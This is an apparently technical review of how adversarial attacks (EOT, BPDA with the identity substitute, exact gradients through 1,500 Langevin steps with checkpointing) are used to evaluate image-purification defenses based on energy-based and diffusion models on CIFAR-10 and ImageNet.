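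For a Langevin purifier, a fixed total number of chains runs faster when it is divided among fewer attack steps, because a graphics card can run many chains in parallel. The attack steps have to run one after another, as do the 1,500 steps within each chain. But the attack still needs enough steps to make use of its gradients. Five attack steps with 150 chains each, 750 in total, would give accurate gradients but too few steps to make much use of them, since the attack needs four just to reach the edge of the allowed set.

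### Randomness and invariance

Gao and colleagues also make a theoretical argument against random defenses. They call a classifier invariant to a random transformation if it gives the same label for every draw of the transformation. A defender wants invariance because otherwise the noise causes errors on natural images. But a perfectly invariant classifier behaves as though the defense were absent, so the defense gives it no protection.

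*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* proves this trade-off in a small model. Each example is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution centered at +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the attacker may shift it by 1. The defense adds noise with mean 1 and variance 1. The defender can leave the classifier unchanged, retrain it on noisy examples, or retrain it and take a majority vote over many runs. The first two accuracy columns follow the paper's appendix, which measures robustness only among examples the classifier gets right before the attack. The last column is the product of the first two.

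| Classifier | Natural accuracy | Still right after attack, among those | Right after attack, among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

In this setting, the noise did not improve robust accuracy as usually defined, over all examples. It appears to add 11 points only because it caused fragile examples to be misclassified before the attack, which removed them from the count. Retraining and voting eliminate this apparent gain.

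Experiments with real networks show a similar trade-off. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on images transformed by BaRT, a defense that combines several random transformations, natural accuracy rose above 90% and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%.

It is less clear how far the argument extends to purifiers. The proof covers noise that ignores the content of the image, whereas a Langevin chain follows a learned energy and could in principle remove an attack while preserving the class. Gao and colleagues suggest that a better defense might vary only on attacked inputs, and they say that fully understanding DiffPure would take substantial further work. Liu and colleagues object that the invariance account of diffusion purifiers lacks experimental support, but they agree that researchers should separate robustness due to randomness from robustness due to purification,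 and they propose a way to measure the difference.

### Attackers who know the seed

In this measurement, the attacker knows the noise. A computer generates its random numbers from a seed, so an attacker who learns the seed or the generator's internal state can reproduce every draw, about 4.6 million numbers for one Langevin chain of 1,500 steps. The purifier is then a deterministic function, so the attacker does not need EOT, and any remaining robustness must come from the transformation itself or from a weakness in the attack.

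Liu and colleagues tested two diffusion purifiers this way on CIFAR-10, one based on DDPM and the other on DDIM. Both add noise to the image at the start, but the DDPM purifier adds more during denoising, while the DDIM purifier denoises deterministically. When the attacker knew only the initial noise, the DDPM purifier kept much of its robustness and the DDIM purifier lost almost all of it. The DDPM purifier lost its robustness only when the attacker also knew the later noise. If the initial noise protected mainly by washing out the attack, as earlier accounts held, the two purifiers should have behaved alike.

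*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) lists the accuracies from this experiment. The table shows them beside the results with unknown noise, for which Liu and colleagues averaged ten samples per step. It also includes the same comparison by Liu and Wei.

| Purifier | Tested by | Unknown noise, with EOT | Known noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | Liu and colleagues | 47.27% | 16.8% |
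| DDIM | Liu and colleagues | 42.19% | 4.98% |
| DDPM | Liu and Wei | 59.3% | 23.7% |

Liu and colleagues then trained the diffusion models on attacked images. When the attacker knew the noise, accuracy rose from 4.98% to 39.16% for DDIM but only from 16.8% to 17.09% for DDPM. Training can therefore make a purifier more robust without relying on secret noise, though the same training may not work for every sampler.

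Liu and Wei attribute the robustness under known noise to compression. With the noise fixed, their DDPM purifier shrinks the neighborhood around an image to about a quarter of its radius, so an attacker's change is less likely to cross a class boundary. Stronger purification compresses more, and accuracy under known noise rises from 0.1% when noise is added for 10 diffusion steps before being removed to 23.7% at 100 steps and 35.3% at 150. When the noise varies, purified copies of one image spread over more than three times the original radius.

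*PurSAMERE* removes the randomness from the defense. Its purifier searches near the input for an image that a generative model can reconstruct well from noisy copies, and it uses the same noise every time. Hoang and colleagues report 85.68% natural accuracy and 69.08% robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the noise. They compare the robust accuracy with the 39.16% above.

The comparison is uneven because Hoang and colleagues used the identity in the backward pass, while the first version of the diffusion study, *Towards Better Adversarial Purification via Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training* (2024), describes its gradients as precise. Hoang and colleagues also trained their classifier partly on purified images. They describe the known-noise setting as giving a reliable lower bound on accuracy, but a lower bound would require the best possible attack. Because their gradient is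 approximate, 69.08% is only an upper limit, and the smooth EBM shows that accuracy under full gradients can be far below such a limit.

### Does unknown noise protect, or only raise the cost?

Liu and Wei treat the gap between known and unknown noise as gradient masking, meaning that the weak points exist but the randomness keeps the attacker from finding them. As evidence, they report that perturbations made for two different seeds had an average correlation of only 0.08, and that an attack made for one seed left 77.4% accuracy under another. EOT raised the correlation with the best attack for a given seed to only 0.17. They therefore regard EOT as a transfer attack, which is optimized against one system and then tried on another.

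But part of the gap would remain under a perfect attack. Let e(δ, z) be 1 if perturbation δ causes an error under noise z, and 0 otherwise. Then

max over δ of E[ e(δ, z) ] ≤ E[ max over δ of e(δ, z) ]

The left side describes an attacker who must choose one perturbation before the defender draws the noise, and the right side describes one who sees the noise first. Suppose the noise selects one of ten versions of a classifier at random, and each version has a single weak point that the others lack. An attacker who knows the noise always succeeds, while one who doesn't can succeed at most a tenth of the time, however much computation they use. Gao and colleagues similarly recommend randomizing over independent subproblems, so that an attack has to defeat all of them.

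The correlations support the same conclusion. If averaging only combined perturbations from many seeds, a correlation of 0.08 between seeds would limit the result's correlation with the best attack for a new seed to √0.08, or about 0.28, however many chains were used. The transfer argument also assumes that the evaluator scores the label from a single purification run. When the label comes from an average over many chains, EOT attacks nearly the same function that determines the label.

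The argument that randomness only makes attacks take more work rests on attacks that succeeded without knowing the noise. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) tracked the attacker's progress on 100 ImageNet images. Deterministic defenses failed quickly, while random ones took 20 to 140 iterations to reach 60% confidence in the attacker's result, but the attack approached full confidence against all of them. The random defenses also required larger perturbations, which under a fixed bound would count as real robustness rather than extra work for the attacker. Gao and colleagues argue that random preprocessing mainly hinders attackers who can make few queries or know little about the transformation. Being able to retry also helps the attacker, as Kassis and colleagues found for diffusion purifiers.

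Du and colleagues' full-gradient attack on the long-run Langevin defense left the smooth EBM with 6.08% accuracy on newly drawn chains. Even if the defense had not kept its noise secret, the attack could have lowered accuracy by at most another 6.08 points.

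## Replacing the sampler by the identity in the backward pass

For every random chain, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image that entered the purifier. This takes one ordinary backward pass through the classifier, then backpropagation through 1,500 Langevin steps, each of which already contains a gradient of the energy network. The attack in Hill and colleagues' 2021 evaluation runs the whole chain forward but treats it as the identity in the backward pass, so it needs only the classifier's gradient.

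### A substitute for the backward pass

Let z = T(x) be the purified image for one fixed sequence of noise. By the chain rule,

∇ₓ L(f(T(x)), y) = Jᵀ v, with v = ∇_z L(f(z), y) at z = T(x)

Here v is the gradient of the base classifier alone, computed at the purified image. J is the purifier's Jacobian, a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix of the rates at which each output value changes with each input value, and Jᵀ is its transpose. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces J with the Jacobian of a simpler function g that behaves roughly like T. The forward pass still runs the real defense, so v is computed at an image the classifier could actually receive.

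The simplest substitute is g(x) = x. Its Jacobian is the identity matrix, so the attack gradient is v. The attacker works out how to change the purified image and makes that change to the original. If a little more red in one pixel of the purified ship would push the classifier toward "frog", the attack adds red to the same pixel of the input. Athalye and colleagues trace the idea to the straight-through estimator, an older method for training networks with parts that have no useful derivative. They justify the substitution for purifiers by noting that many are designed to return an image close to their input.

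Other defenses need a different substitute. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for brighter pixels, so its output changes in jumps and has no useful derivative. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding in the forward pass and replaced each jump with a ramp in the backward pass. The defense's designers had measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with their own attack, at a perturbation bound of about 8/255, and BPDA reduced it to 0%.

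The real defense has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times weaker against thermometer encoding and useless against the purifier PixelDefend. They also found that BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because each step is slightly wrong and the errors have to average out.

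### Defenses that BPDA broke

PixelDefend looks for the most probable image, according to a generative model, within a small distance of the input. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier. They dismissed attacks through the purifier because differentiating the purifier would take too much computation and the gradients would vanish. BPDA does not need those gradients, and Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce accuracy to 9%.

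"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" used the identity for JPEG compression and for reducing the number of brightness levels. It combined BPDA with averaging over the randomness (EOT) for two defenses that were also random: one that deletes random pixels and fills them in smoothly, and one that rebuilds the picture from patches of clean images. The strongest of these transformations had a reported accuracy above 60% on ImageNet, which the new attack reduced to 0%.

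BPDA was less successful against Defense-GAN, fooling it on 45% of images. Defense-GAN replaces a handwritten digit with the nearest image that a generator network can produce. Athalye and colleagues showed that the generator can produce adversarial images, which a perfect search for the nearest image would leave unchanged. The actual search is imprecise and alters them, which accounts for much of the defense's remaining accuracy.

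ME-Net, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2019, deletes random pixels, reconstructs the image from the rest, and trains the classifier on reconstructed images. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it with BPDA and EOT in 2020. Hill and colleagues list its robust accuracy under this attack as 15%, and because of such results they called BPDA with EOT the strongest known attack on defenses that transform the input.

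The identity substitution, however, has succeeded mostly against purifiers that stay close to the input, as PixelDefend does by design. The long Langevin chain has no such limit, and Hill and colleagues consider this freedom essential. They criticize the earlier energy-based model IGEBM for confining its sampler to a ball around the input, where part of the attacker's pattern would always survive. The same freedom makes the identity a less natural substitute for the chain.

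### The 2021 attack line by line

With H attack replicates ending at the purified images x̂(1) to x̂(H), the attack gradient is

g(x) = (1/H) · Σ_h ∇_{x̂(h)} L( (1/H) · Σ_j f(x̂(j)), y )

For each CIFAR-10 image, the attacker differentiates the loss of the averaged logits with respect to each of the H purified images, then averages the H gradients and applies the result to the unpurified image.

1. Classify the natural image with 150 chains. If the label is wrong, count the image as a failure and stop.
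2. Choose a random starting point within 8/255 of the natural image and clip it to valid pixel values.
3. Run 15 chains of 1,500 Langevin steps from the current attack image, with noise scale τ = 0.01, and average the logits to get a provisional label.
4. Compute g(x) from the same 15 chains.
5. If the provisional label is wrong, run 150 chains. If their average is also wrong, record a break and stop.
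6. Otherwise, move every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction of the sign of g(x), and clip any value that has left the allowed set.
7. Return to line 3 until the attack has taken 50 steps and checked the last image.

Hill and colleagues used five random restarts on all 10,000 test images, so an image counted as robust had survived up to 250 attack steps. They report that one evaluation took 2.5 days on four graphics cards, and nearly all of that time went to running the forward chains. Computing a gradient of the base classifier takes about as long as 30 Langevin steps, so when the identity replaces the sampler in the backward pass, that pass adds only about 2% to the running time of a 1,500-step chain.

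The defense kept 54.90% robust accuracy. Hill and colleagues compare it with three adversarially trained networks: the standard one by Mądry and colleagues, one by Zhang and colleagues (2019) that balances robustness against natural accuracy, and one by Carmon and colleagues (2019) that learns from additional unlabelled images.

| Defense | Attack | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
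| Langevin purifier | BPDA with EOT | 84.12% | 54.90% |
| Mądry and colleagues | PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | PGD | 84.9% | 56.43% |
| Carmon and colleagues | PGD | 89.7% | 62.5% |

A classifier with ordinary training behind the purifier thus appeared safer than a classifier with standard adversarial training. The closest precedents in the same comparison were far weaker. PixelDefend had 9% robust accuracy, and an earlier Langevin defense by Srinivasan and colleagues had 0.48% under PGD.

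In the table, PGD on an adversarially trained network uses that network's true gradient, while the attack on the purifier replaces most of the computation with the identity in the backward pass. All four robust accuracies are upper limits, and the purifier's could be much looser than the others. Under the ℓ₂ norm, which limits the total size of a change instead of the change to each pixel, Hill and colleagues found the purifier much more robust than standard adversarial training at medium and large bounds. They suggest that adversarial training does worse because it prepares a network for one kind of attack. A poor attack gradient would also favor the purifier in this comparison.

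### Accuracy and chain length

Hill and colleagues repeated this attack on 1,000 test images with chains of different lengths. Robustness rose from almost none at 100 steps to a plateau near 2,000 steps. They used seven attack replicates instead of 15, which makes all the accuracies slightly too high.

They interpret the rise in measured accuracy with chain length as the gradual removal of the attacker's pattern. But a longer chain also moves the purifier further from the identity, which weakens an attack that uses the identity in the backward pass. Both effects raise measured accuracy, but only removing the pattern makes the defense safer. An accuracy curve measured with the identity at every chain length can't separate the two effects.

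### What the identity leaves out

Using the identity rests on two separate assumptions, that the purifier barely moves the image and that its Jacobian is close to the identity matrix. Only the Jacobian appears in the chain rule. A purifier that added the same fixed pattern to every image could move each one a long way and still have the identity as its exact Jacobian. Rounding pixel values to whole brightness steps hardly moves an image, yet its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The identity still works well for rounding because the output follows the input over several brightness steps. Whether the identity works therefore depends on how the purified image responds to changes about as large as an attack step.

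For one Langevin step, the Jacobian is

I − (τ²/2) ∇²U(x(k))

where I is the identity matrix and ∇²U, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the energy. The chain's Jacobian is the product of 1,500 such matrices. Since τ²/2 is only 0.00005, a single step is very close to the identity unless the energy curves sharply. (With piecewise-linear activations, the Hessian is zero almost everywhere and the two gradients coincide, but the energy still bends where the linear pieces meet, so changes of attack size can still shrink or grow.)

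A simplified case shows how small departures accumulate. Suppose the energy around an image is a bowl with constant curvature h in a given direction. Each step multiplies a difference in that direction by 1 − (τ²/2)h. The sampler's noise spreads the image in that direction until the standard deviation settles at about 1/√h. The table gives the share of an attacker's change that remains.

| Spread the energy permits | Curvature h | Left after 100 steps | Left after 1,500 steps |
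|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (about ε) | 1,111 | 0.3% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 61% | 0.05% |
| 0.3 | 11 | 95% | 43% |
| 1 | 1 | 99.5% | 93% |

After 100 steps, the chain preserves most of a change except in the tightest directions. The identity is a fair substitute, and the purifier offers little protection, which fits the measured curve. After 1,500 steps, only changes in the loosest directions survive. The exact gradient Jᵀv gives almost no weight to the other directions, but the identity gradient weights all directions equally, so much of the attacker's perturbation goes into detail that the chain will erase. Because each pixel value can change by at most ε, this leaves less room for changes that would have survived.

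If the chain shrank every change by the same factor, using the identity would not harm the attack, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component. Uneven shrinkage makes the attack inefficient, but in a fixed bowl a small step along v would still raise the loss. A real chain passes through regions where the energy curves in different directions, and the product of the steps' Jacobians can rotate a change as well as shrink it. Brightening an input pixel may then darken part of the purified picture or affect a different part, so following v may lower the loss.

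Moving the image a long way matters indirectly, because it can shift the positions of features. If the chain has redrawn a ship's mast two pixels to the left, v gives the changes to make to the new mast, but the attack applies them at the same pixel positions in the input image, where the mast is two pixels to the right.

### Measurements on diffusion purifiers

The identity has a similar weakness against purifiers that use diffusion models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, mapped how several purifiers change an unattacked image. Smoothing filters and JPEG compression largely preserved its structure, while diffusion purifiers made stronger, structured changes. Wang and colleagues conclude that the identity approximates the simple purifiers reasonably well but the diffusion purifiers badly.

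These maps show that the image moves, but they don't determine the Jacobian. In a more direct measurement from the same work, Wang and colleagues added random patterns to an image, raising or lowering each pixel value by 16/255. They purified each altered image ten times and compared the average result with the purified original. If the Jacobian were the identity, each output value would rise or fall with the corresponding input value. At many locations, the output instead moved in the same direction whether the input was raised or lowered, and at a smaller number of locations it hardly moved. Stronger purifiers had more locations of these two kinds. Sampling noise in the shared baseline could explain some of the one-way movement, but a perturbation of 16/255 that passed through unchanged should still have been visible under moderate noise.

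They also ran two attacks through a short diffusion purifier, differing only in the backward pass, and tested the resulting images on DiffPure. The attack that used the identity fooled DiffPure on 15.8% of images, and the one that used gradients through the short purifier fooled it on 63.6%. These figures measure transfer between purifiers at a bound of 4/255, not DiffPure's robustness against a direct attack.

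None of these experiments included a Langevin purifier with an energy-based model, so applying the explanation to one is an inference. It is a reasonable inference because 1,500 Langevin steps lower natural accuracy by about 11 points, so they must substantially alter many unattacked images.

### Learning a better substitute

An attacker can also train a network to imitate the purifier and differentiate that network instead. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Keep It Real* on defenses that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. Their substitute is a U-Net, a common image-to-image network. They compared it with the identity and with gradients through the compressor. For JPEG, which rounds its values, they computed those gradients through a smooth version. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 8/255, under attacks that normally ran for ten steps. All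 the compressors except JPEG are neural networks.

| Compressor | No attack | Identity | U-Net | Compressor's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 3.18% | 0.02% | 78.72% |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 10.01% | 0.24% | 5.19% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 27.24% | 4.98% | 9.01% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 32.19% | 7.98% | 6.65% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 50.77% | 26.64% | 23.92% |

The U-Net gave a stronger attack than the identity on every compressor in the table. The difference was largest for HiFiC and CRDR, which reconstruct realistic pictures by generating plausible detail. An evaluator who used only the identity would have measured CRDR's robust accuracy at about twice the value found with either of the other two attacks.

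The compressor's own gradient was slightly better than the U-Net's on HiFiC and CRDR, but it was useless on Hyperprior, where Räber and colleagues got about the same accuracy when they replaced it with random noise. An attacker can therefore do better with a substitute gradient than with the exact one, even when the exact one can be computed. Athalye and colleagues had already noted that BPDA can provide a more useful gradient for differentiable networks.

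Räber and colleagues argue that realistic reconstruction makes a defense inherently harder to attack. At equal attack strength, the high-realism version of CRDR kept more accuracy than the low-realism one, but much of its apparent robustness was due to the attacks being short. On 5,000 images, the high-realism version's accuracy fell from 24.36% to 6.46% when the attack using the compressor's gradient ran for 400 steps instead of 10.

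Their compressors are deterministic, whereas a Langevin purifier produces a different image each time it runs. A network trained to minimize the squared error on such outputs would learn their average. Its derivative would describe how that average changes with the input, and could miss changes that push some chains toward another class. A close match in output would not guarantee a close match in derivative, for the same reason that a small displacement doesn't. A learned substitute for the long chain might still improve on the identity, but the results on compressors don't establish that it would.

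### The argument from chaos

Hill and colleagues offer a reason to expect that BPDA would fail against their defense however long it ran. They measure the maximal Lyapunov exponent,

λ = lim (1/t) · log( |δX(t)| / |δX(0)| ) as t grows

where δX(0) is an infinitesimal difference between two images and δX(t) is the difference after both have followed the dynamics for time t. The system is chaotic if λ is positive.

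Hill and colleagues multiplied the noise in each Langevin step by a factor η and measured the exponent λ for many values of η. With weak noise, λ was zero and the sampler produced oversaturated images, while with strong noise, λ was positive and the images dissolved into noise. The defense uses η = 1, which is just above the transition, in a narrow range where the images look realistic. They conclude that "informative attack gradients cannot be generated through chaotic transformation". A small change from one attack step to the next grows along the chain, so the gradient at the old purified image may have little bearing on the new one.

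In its strongest form, the argument applies to exact gradients as well as the identity. Suppose a small difference grows a millionfold over 1,500 steps. The exact gradient through that chain would be enormous, dominated by the few directions that grow fastest, and accurate only for changes far smaller than an attack step of 2/255. An attacker with unlimited memory and correct code could compute it and still not know which way to move. Averaging over many chains would help only slowly, because each chain would contribute a huge gradient in a nearly unrelated direction.

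How much of this applies depends on the size of the exponent λ. If λ were 0.01 per step, differences would grow by a factor of about 3.3 million over 1,500 steps. At 0.001 per step, they would grow by a factor of 4.5, which is not a serious obstacle. Just above the transition, λ could be close to either value, so knowing its sign is not enough. The exponent also describes how infinitesimal differences grow over unlimited time, while the attack makes finite changes to the input of a finite chain.

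A large exponent would still describe only individual chains. The defense assigns its label from an average over chains, and that average can change smoothly with the input even when each chain is chaotic. Two starting images may lead to unrelated purified images under the same noise and still be classified as "ship" in nearly the same share of runs. The label must depend on the input in a fairly stable way, because otherwise the defense could not classify 84.12% of natural images correctly. Information about the class therefore survives the 1,500 steps, and an attacker only needs to change that information.

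The attack results also contradict the claim that BPDA gets no useful gradients. BPDA runs the chain forward and treats it as the identity in the backward pass, yet it broke many more images than PGD on the base classifier did.

More seriously, the argument describes obfuscated gradients, which don't rule out adversarial examples. PixelDefend's designers also discounted such attacks because their purifier was hard to differentiate, and BPDA broke the defense. Chaos may explain why the identity is a worse substitute for a longer and noisier computation, but another attack may not need the gradient that chaos spoils.

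The smooth EBM is the closest available test of the claim. It kept 49.80% accuracy when Du and colleagues attacked it with the identity and 6.08% when they used full gradients. An attack with the identity can therefore make a long-run Langevin defense look about half robust when adversarial examples exist for nearly every image. The result doesn't show that the original sampler was less chaotic than Hill and colleagues measured, because retraining may have changed the Lyapunov exponent.

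## Computing the exact gradient through 1,500 sampling steps

Du and colleagues attack the smooth EBM by differentiating the loss through every Langevin step. With the noise fixed, this takes only the chain rule, but a graphics card cannot hold the intermediate results of 1,500 steps, so the attack has to recompute them. Du and colleagues retrained the model because the original energy network's activation function makes the exact gradient equal to the identity gradient.

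### The Jacobian of the chain

The Jacobian given earlier comes from differentiating one Langevin step with respect to its input image x(k). The noise drops out because it does not depend on the image, and the energy gradient contributes its Hessian ∇²U, so the Jacobian of step k is

J(k) = I − (τ²/2) ∇²U(x(k))

and the Jacobian of the whole chain is the product J(1499) · … · J(1) · J(0). The noise still affects this product indirectly, since it determines where the chain goes and hence where each Hessian is evaluated.

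An attacker never needs the product itself. The backward pass starts with v, the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and works back one step at a time:

g(1500) = v, and g(k) = g(k+1) − (τ²/2) ∇²U(x(k)) g(k+1)

The final vector g(0) is the attack gradient. A Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072², or about 9.4 million, entries, but the recursion needs only its product with one vector. To get this product, the code computes the energy gradient, takes its dot product with g(k+1) and differentiates the result with respect to the image. In PyTorch, the code must set create_graph=True to keep the energy gradient differentiable. Otherwise PyTorch treats that gradient as a constant, every Jacobian becomes the identity, and the program returns the BPDA gradient without warning.

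In one dimension, with curvature h and τ = 0.01, each step multiplies the gradient by 1 − 0.00005h, so the gradient grows wherever the curvature is negative.

| Curvature at every step | Factor per step | Factor after 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (a valley) | 0.995 | 0.0005 |
| 0 (a uniform slope) | 1 | 1 |
| −100 (a ridge) | 1.005 | about 1,800 |

If the curvature varies along the chain, the overall factor is approximately exp(−0.075 × average curvature). For example, a chain with curvature 100 for half its steps and −100 for the other half multiplies the gradient by about 0.98. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) describes the same behaviour for iterated systems in general, where the gradient grows or shrinks exponentially with the number of steps if every step has the same Jacobian.

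PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so this factor affects the attack only where it differs between directions. A direction with average curvature −10 ends up with about 4.5 times the weight of one with average curvature 10, whereas the identity gives both the same weight.

### Recomputing the chain to save memory

Automatic differentiation works backward through a record of the forward computation, normally keeping it all in GPU memory. Each Langevin step contains a forward and a backward pass through the energy network, and differentiating the step requires intermediate results from both. The record grows in proportion to the number of steps.

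Diffusion purifiers have the same memory problem. According to *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), differentiating through five denoising steps of one model for 256-by-256 images takes up to 25 GB. Kang and colleagues found that ordinary backpropagation through a CIFAR-10 purifier could not reach 30 diffusion steps with a batch of 16 images. Du and colleagues tested the smooth EBM with a single CIFAR-10 image on a 16 GB card, and ordinary backpropagation no longer fit in memory after 150 steps. If 150 steps nearly filled the card, 1,500 would need about 160 GB.

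Gradient checkpointing discards most of the forward pass's intermediate results and recomputes them during the backward pass. *Low-Memory Neural Network Training* (2019) traces the method to Griewank and Walther (2000). In *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016) applied it to deep networks in general. They divide a network of n layers into k segments and store only the output of each segment. The backward pass then reruns one segment at a time, starting from its stored input. Memory use is proportional to n/k + k, where n/k is the length of the segment being rerun and k is the number of stored outputs, and is smallest when k is about √n. The method reduced memory use for a 1,000-layer image classifier from 48 GB to 7 GB.

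Du and colleagues make every Langevin step its own segment. For one chain, their procedure is:

1. Run all 1,500 steps from the current attack image without keeping a record for differentiation. Save each image x(k) and its noise z(k) in the computer's main memory.
2. Classify the purified image and compute v.
3. Load x(1499) and z(1499) onto the graphics card and repeat that one step, this time keeping the record.
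4. Multiply the incoming gradient by the step's Jacobian and discard the record.
5. Repeat lines 3 and 4 for each earlier step, down to x(0).

With several attack replicates, the loss depends on the averaged logits, so line 2 computes a separate v for each chain. The attacker propagates each v back through its chain and sums the results at the input.

Replaying a step requires its original image, because a new random chain would pass through different images with different Hessians. The saved noise z(k) is unnecessary in a Langevin chain, because the Jacobian does not contain it and the procedure has already saved the next image. Omitting the noise would halve the storage. An evaluator who saves only every fortieth image does need the noise, or the seed that generated it, to reconstruct the images in between.

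### Constant memory, longer running time

Du and colleagues describe memory use as constant in the number of sampling steps, which is true of the record on the graphics card because it never covers more than one step. The saved images still accumulate in main memory, as the k in Chen and colleagues' formula implies.

For CIFAR-10, this storage is small. An image of 3,072 numbers at four bytes each takes 12 KB, so the images and noise of one 1,500-step chain take 37 MB, and those of 20 chains take about 740 MB. At 256 by 256 pixels, the images alone would take 1.2 GB per chain and 24 GB for 20 chains. At that size, it may be worth saving fewer images and recomputing more. In the extreme case Chen and colleagues describe, memory grows only with the logarithm of the number of layers, but the forward computation also grows by a logarithmic factor.

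For the same number of steps, checkpointing took Du and colleagues twice as long as ordinary backpropagation. Chen and colleagues expected it to add only about a third to the total time, because it requires one extra forward pass and they estimated that a backward pass takes nearly twice as long as a forward pass. Some of the difference may come from moving 1,500 images between main memory and the graphics card and setting up 1,500 separate derivative computations.

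The full attack uses 20 chains of 1,500 Langevin steps at each of 100 attack steps, so it runs 3 million Langevin steps forward for each image and then replays them all. Attacking 510 images took 4.5 days on four workstations with three 12 GB graphics cards each. At the same rate, all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about three months.

They also compared the checkpointed gradient with the one from ordinary backpropagation. The two agreed to between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷, close to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. They could compare them only on chains short enough to fit in memory, but the result is reasonable evidence for longer chains too, because the program repeats the same operation at every step. An evaluator who repeats the check should use the relative difference, since two near-zero gradients will be close in absolute terms even if one is wrong.

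The check also can't detect a Hessian that is wrongly zero, because both methods differentiate the same code for a Langevin step and would agree on the identity gradient.

### Why LeakyReLU gives the identity

The original energy network has a Hessian of zero almost everywhere because its activation function, the nonlinear function between its linear layers, is LeakyReLU. LeakyReLU returns a positive input unchanged and multiplies a negative one by 0.05. Its slope is therefore 1 for positive inputs and 0.05 for negative ones, and its second derivative is zero everywhere except where the slope changes.

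For an energy network with one hidden layer,

U(x) = Σ c(j) φ(w(j)·x + b(j))

∇²U(x) = Σ c(j) φ″(w(j)·x + b(j)) w(j) w(j)ᵀ

where φ is the activation function, w(j) and b(j) are the weights and bias of hidden unit j, and c(j) is its output weight. Every term contains φ″, so with LeakyReLU the Hessian is zero unless some unit's input is exactly zero. Adding more layers does not change this, because a composition of piecewise-linear functions is also piecewise linear. The energy landscape consists of flat facets joined at creases. The energy gradient is constant across each facet and jumps at the crease.

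Every J(k) is then the identity matrix, and so is their product. The full gradient through 1,500 steps therefore equals v, the gradient that BPDA obtains without differentiating the chain. Du and colleagues note that PGD and BPDA become equivalent for this reason. So the 2021 attack by Hill and colleagues already used the exact gradient along each chain of their own energy network. Differentiating through every step would have given the same gradient but taken more memory and time.

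### The smooth replacement

To obtain a useful second derivative, Du and colleagues kept the network's structure, replaced the activation function and trained the energy model again. Their replacement, SoftLeakyReLU, is

φ(u) = (1 − a)u + a√(u² + e²) − ae, with a = 0.49 and e = 0.01

Here e is a fixed width, not the base of natural logarithms. For inputs far from zero, the square root is close to |u|, so the function approaches two straight lines with slopes 1 and 0.02. Near zero it curves smoothly from one to the other. Its derivatives are

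φ′(u) = 0.51 + 0.49u / √(u² + 0.0001)

φ″(u) = 0.000049 / (u² + 0.0001)^(3/2)

| Input u | LeakyReLU slope | SoftLeakyReLU slope | SoftLeakyReLU second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 17 |
| 0 | jumps from 0.05 to 1 | 0.51 | 49 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.86 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.05 |

About 71% of the change in slope occurs between −0.01 and 0.01, so the curvature of the energy is concentrated in narrow bands where the creases used to be. A chain passing through a band now has a Jacobian that differs from the identity. The replacement's slope for negative inputs is 0.02 instead of 0.05, so it is not an exact smoothing of the original. Setting a = 0.475 would have matched the original slope.

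Du and colleagues also argue for changing the activation because gradients shrink as they pass through LeakyReLU layers. Five layers with a slope of 0.05 would multiply a gradient by 0.05⁵, or about 0.0000003, and they argue that such small gradients explain why BPDA fails. This explanation does not follow from the equivalence between PGD and BPDA, and it fails on closer examination.

The slopes of the energy network determine the size of ∇U, which moves the image during the forward pass, but they do not multiply the attack gradient. With LeakyReLU, the backward pass multiplies that gradient by the identity 1,500 times, so it stays exactly as large as v. BPDA does not differentiate the energy network in the backward pass, so the slopes cannot shrink the BPDA gradient either.

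By this argument, the replacement is also worse, because five layers with a slope of 0.02 would give 0.02⁵, or about 0.000000003, a hundred times smaller than the figure for LeakyReLU. If ∇U were that small, the noise would destroy the image, yet the original purifier still classifies most natural images correctly. The zero second derivative is enough to explain why differentiating the chain adds nothing to BPDA.

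### The gradient of each chain and the gradient of the average

The attacker needs the gradient of an average over chains, which can differ from the average of the chains' gradients. This explains how the purifier can protect against an attack on the base classifier even though the exact Jacobian of every original chain is the identity. An identity Jacobian would mean that the chain passes on every small change at full size, and a purifier that preserved the attacker's pattern would offer no protection against such an attack.

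The simplest example is a function that is 1 when x + Z is positive and 0 otherwise, where Z is standard Gaussian noise. For any fixed Z, the function is a step, so its derivative with respect to x is zero except at the jump, and x + Z lands exactly on the jump with probability zero. The estimated gradient is therefore zero no matter how many draws of Z an attacker averages.

The average of the function is the probability that x + Z is positive, which rises smoothly with x. Its derivative is the Gaussian density

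n(x) = exp(−x²/2) / √(2π)

which is about 0.4 at x = 0. Raising x from 0 to 0.01 carries about 4,000 of every million draws across the jump, and each of them changes the output by a full unit. Differentiating one draw at a time misses this effect because it considers infinitely small changes, which carry no draw across.

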